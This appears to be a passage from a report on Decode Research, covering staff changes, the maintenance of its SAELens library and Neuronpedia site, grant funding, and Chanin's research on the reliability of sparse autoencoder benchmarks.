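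There is no sign that Bloom still has a formal role at Decode. He writes in his forum profile that he "previously" cofounded it. He has also written that members of a government team cannot have significant conflicts of interest, which makes a paid second job unlikely. He still uses the tools, and in May 2026 Lin and Chanin credited him with requesting a feature that lets users edit a model's reply before examining its activations.

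### Tigges's departure

Decode Research submitted its funding request for the Gemma Scope dashboards in the names of Bloom, Tigges and Lin, which is the clearest evidence that Tigges worked there. Nanda later described Tigges as the main person at Decode with a research background, so Tigges seems to have led its scientific work. This also suggests that Bloom left before Tigges, because Nanda would probably not have described Tigges that way if Bloom had still been on the team.

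ML Anthology lists seven publications by Curt Tigges. One examined whether the mechanisms inside language models stay the same during training and across model sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which he wrote with Bloom and others, reached the conclusion stated in its title. Tigges could therefore question sparse autoencoders, Decode's main technique, as well as build tools for them.

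Tigges left before Nanda's comment, which probably dates from the spring or summer of 2025. He may have gone to Goodfire, an interpretability research company, but a search found no confirmation from him or Goodfire. Goodfire's website lists him as an author of *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. The same list includes Nanda and Lin, who work elsewhere, so it does not show who employed Tigges.

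### Chanin and the Manifund grant

Nanda thought it "very helpful to have someone with a research background around", so he was sad to hear that Tigges was leaving. He called Lin "an absolutely cracked engineer" who had made some amazing interfaces, and he thought Decode provided valuable infrastructure for the field. He asked Chanin to apply for a grant, funded the application in full, and wrote that Chanin's research expertise would complement Lin's skills.

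Manifund's *Neel Nanda*, a list of the grants he has made, records $6,800 to support SAELens and other Decode projects. In late 2026, the list dated this grant "over 1 year ago" and slightly later ones "about 1 year ago". It also placed the grant after a donation to the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. The best estimate is therefore spring or summer 2025.

The $6,800 grant was too small to fund a full-time researcher for long. Nanda had earlier given $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on SAEs, or roughly $9,000 to $14,000 a month, and at that rate the grant would pay for less than a month. Chanin may have received other money from Decode, but his papers suggest that he divides his time, so it is safer to call him a Decode researcher than a full-time employee. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) lists him at University College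 London, the MATS fellowship and Decode. He gave the same three affiliations in May, with a university email address.

Nanda wrote that Chanin was "now interested in getting involved". He must have meant involved with Decode Research itself, because Chanin had already worked on SAELens for at least a year. An early change log on Safety CLI, a software security service, shows Chanin reorganising the code that trains SAEs and adding tests. By September 2024 Decode Research listed him and Bloom as the only two maintainers of SAELens, the people who review changes and release new versions.

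Bloom had also been a mentor on *A is for Absorption*, the work by Chanin that Nanda singled out for praise. The paper describes a common fault in SAEs. A feature that seems to respond to every word starting with E may fail on "Europe" because a separate feature for Europe responds instead. A researcher who trusts the first feature's label will miss such cases without knowing it.

### Anthony Duong and the SAELens credits

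Anthony Duong is a SAELens maintainer, but there is no public evidence that he has worked for Decode. The library's suggested citation lists him with Bloom, Tigges and Chanin. Decode Research's change log for October 2025 also records his suggestions on new code for training Matryoshka SAEs.

The list of maintainers doesn't reliably show who is active. PyPI's *SAE Lens*, the package page for an older version, names only Bloom and Chanin. Decode later added Tigges and Duong, and in December 2025 Decode Research still listed all four, although Bloom and Tigges had left. The same page counted 58 contributors. Most of them probably never worked at Decode, since anyone can become a contributor by proposing a code change that a maintainer accepts.

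### The work after the departures

SAELens development continued without its original author. According to piwheels' release record, *sae-lens*, version 6.0.0 came out on 14 July 2025. It was a major rewrite of how users train and load SAEs, and three more versions followed within four days. Decode then released ten versions between 13 and 28 October. By 1 May 2026, the library had reached version 6.43.0 and had about 18,000 downloads a week, according to DepScope's *sae-lens*.

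These counts overstate the work, because the developers often release a small change as a separate version. Three of the October versions came out on one day, and another only changed a publishing setting. But October's releases also included substantial additions, such as the ability to resume an interrupted training run. The change log does not show who published each version, but in January 2026 Chanin and colleagues described SAELens as "actively developed by David Chanin", and Neuronpedia thanked him again in July for keeping up with fixes.

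Chanin also trained new SAEs, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-0.8B* credits him with a set for Qwen 3.5 from May 2026. Outside researchers supplied many of the others. Of eight SAEs that Neuronpedia announced that month for larger models, four came from Adam Karvonen, three from a project called Qwen Scope and one from Bartosz Cywiński. Chanin wrote the code that let SAELens load them.

He has also partly answered Nanda's worry about research expertise. He and Adrià Garriga-Alonso used the artificial features of SynthSAEBench to compare five types of SAE. One type, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed activations well but did not learn the true features.

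In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin then examined SAEBench, which he and his Decode colleagues had helped create. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. At one setting of the targeted probe perturbation test, the average score was 0.094, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. At another setting, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse. Chanin recommended that researchers stop using this test and one other.

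He also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one design choice. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish them with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This matters to Decode's users, who often rely on these tests to choose between similar designs. It also shows that Decode could still produce research critical of its own work after Tigges left.

Lin continued to write for Neuronpedia's blog. He and Chanin both signed its posts in January, April and May 2026, and Lin alone signed the August post that introduced interp-engine. Three outside collaborators also signed posts. Michael Hanna, who develops a circuit-tracing library, signed the January and April posts, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Clément Dumas, who work on other software that Neuronpedia used, signed in January.

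The departures did not slow the blog. Neuronpedia lists five posts from the end of March to December 2025 and eight from January to 9 November 2026. A larger team might still have done more, such as finishing the Gemma Scope 2 dashboards sooner.

### Dependence on Lin and Chanin

Lin would be harder to replace at Neuronpedia than Bloom was at SAELens. Chanin had maintained SAELens with Bloom since 2024, so he already knew the code when Bloom left. Neuronpedia has no publicly known co-maintainer in a similar position. Lin holds the code in his own account and handles uploads to the public site, and the weak documentation he warned of in 2025 could slow down a successor.

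The site's recent technical changes may have increased this dependence. In January 2026 Neuronpedia ran several of its models on NNsight, a library that an outside group maintains. By August Lin had moved all of the site's live tools to interp-engine. The move made the site faster and gave Decode control over a vital piece of software, but also more code to maintain. Interp-engine builds on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, so Lin does not have to maintain all of the underlying code himself.

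SAELens is also vulnerable because it has only one registered maintainer on PyPI, according to DepScope. Other developers may be able to publish through the project's GitHub account, but someone still has to review what they submit. During the surge of July 2026, Neuronpedia thanked four community members by username. More contributions can mean more reviewing for the maintainer, unless some of the contributors become maintainers too.

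Because the code and data are open, users would still have the tools if Lin and Chanin both stopped working on them. In April 2026, ecosyste.ms counted 98 forks of Neuronpedia (copies that people can change independently). But a fork doesn't necessarily have a maintainer, and many people make one only to try out the code or propose a small change.

AI coding tools make it easier for a small team to keep going. Lin built interp-engine with what he called "carefully directed and validated AI assistance", and the October 2025 change log for SAELens includes an entry that begins "clauded", apparently after Anthropic's Claude. These tools could also help a newcomer learn the code or fix a fault. They are less able to replace Lin's working relationships with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which let Neuronpedia publish new methods soon after researchers develop them.

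A successor would also need funding, and the public site could go offline while they looked for it. Users run SAELens on their own computers, so an interruption at Decode would delay fixes and support for new models but wouldn't stop research already under way.
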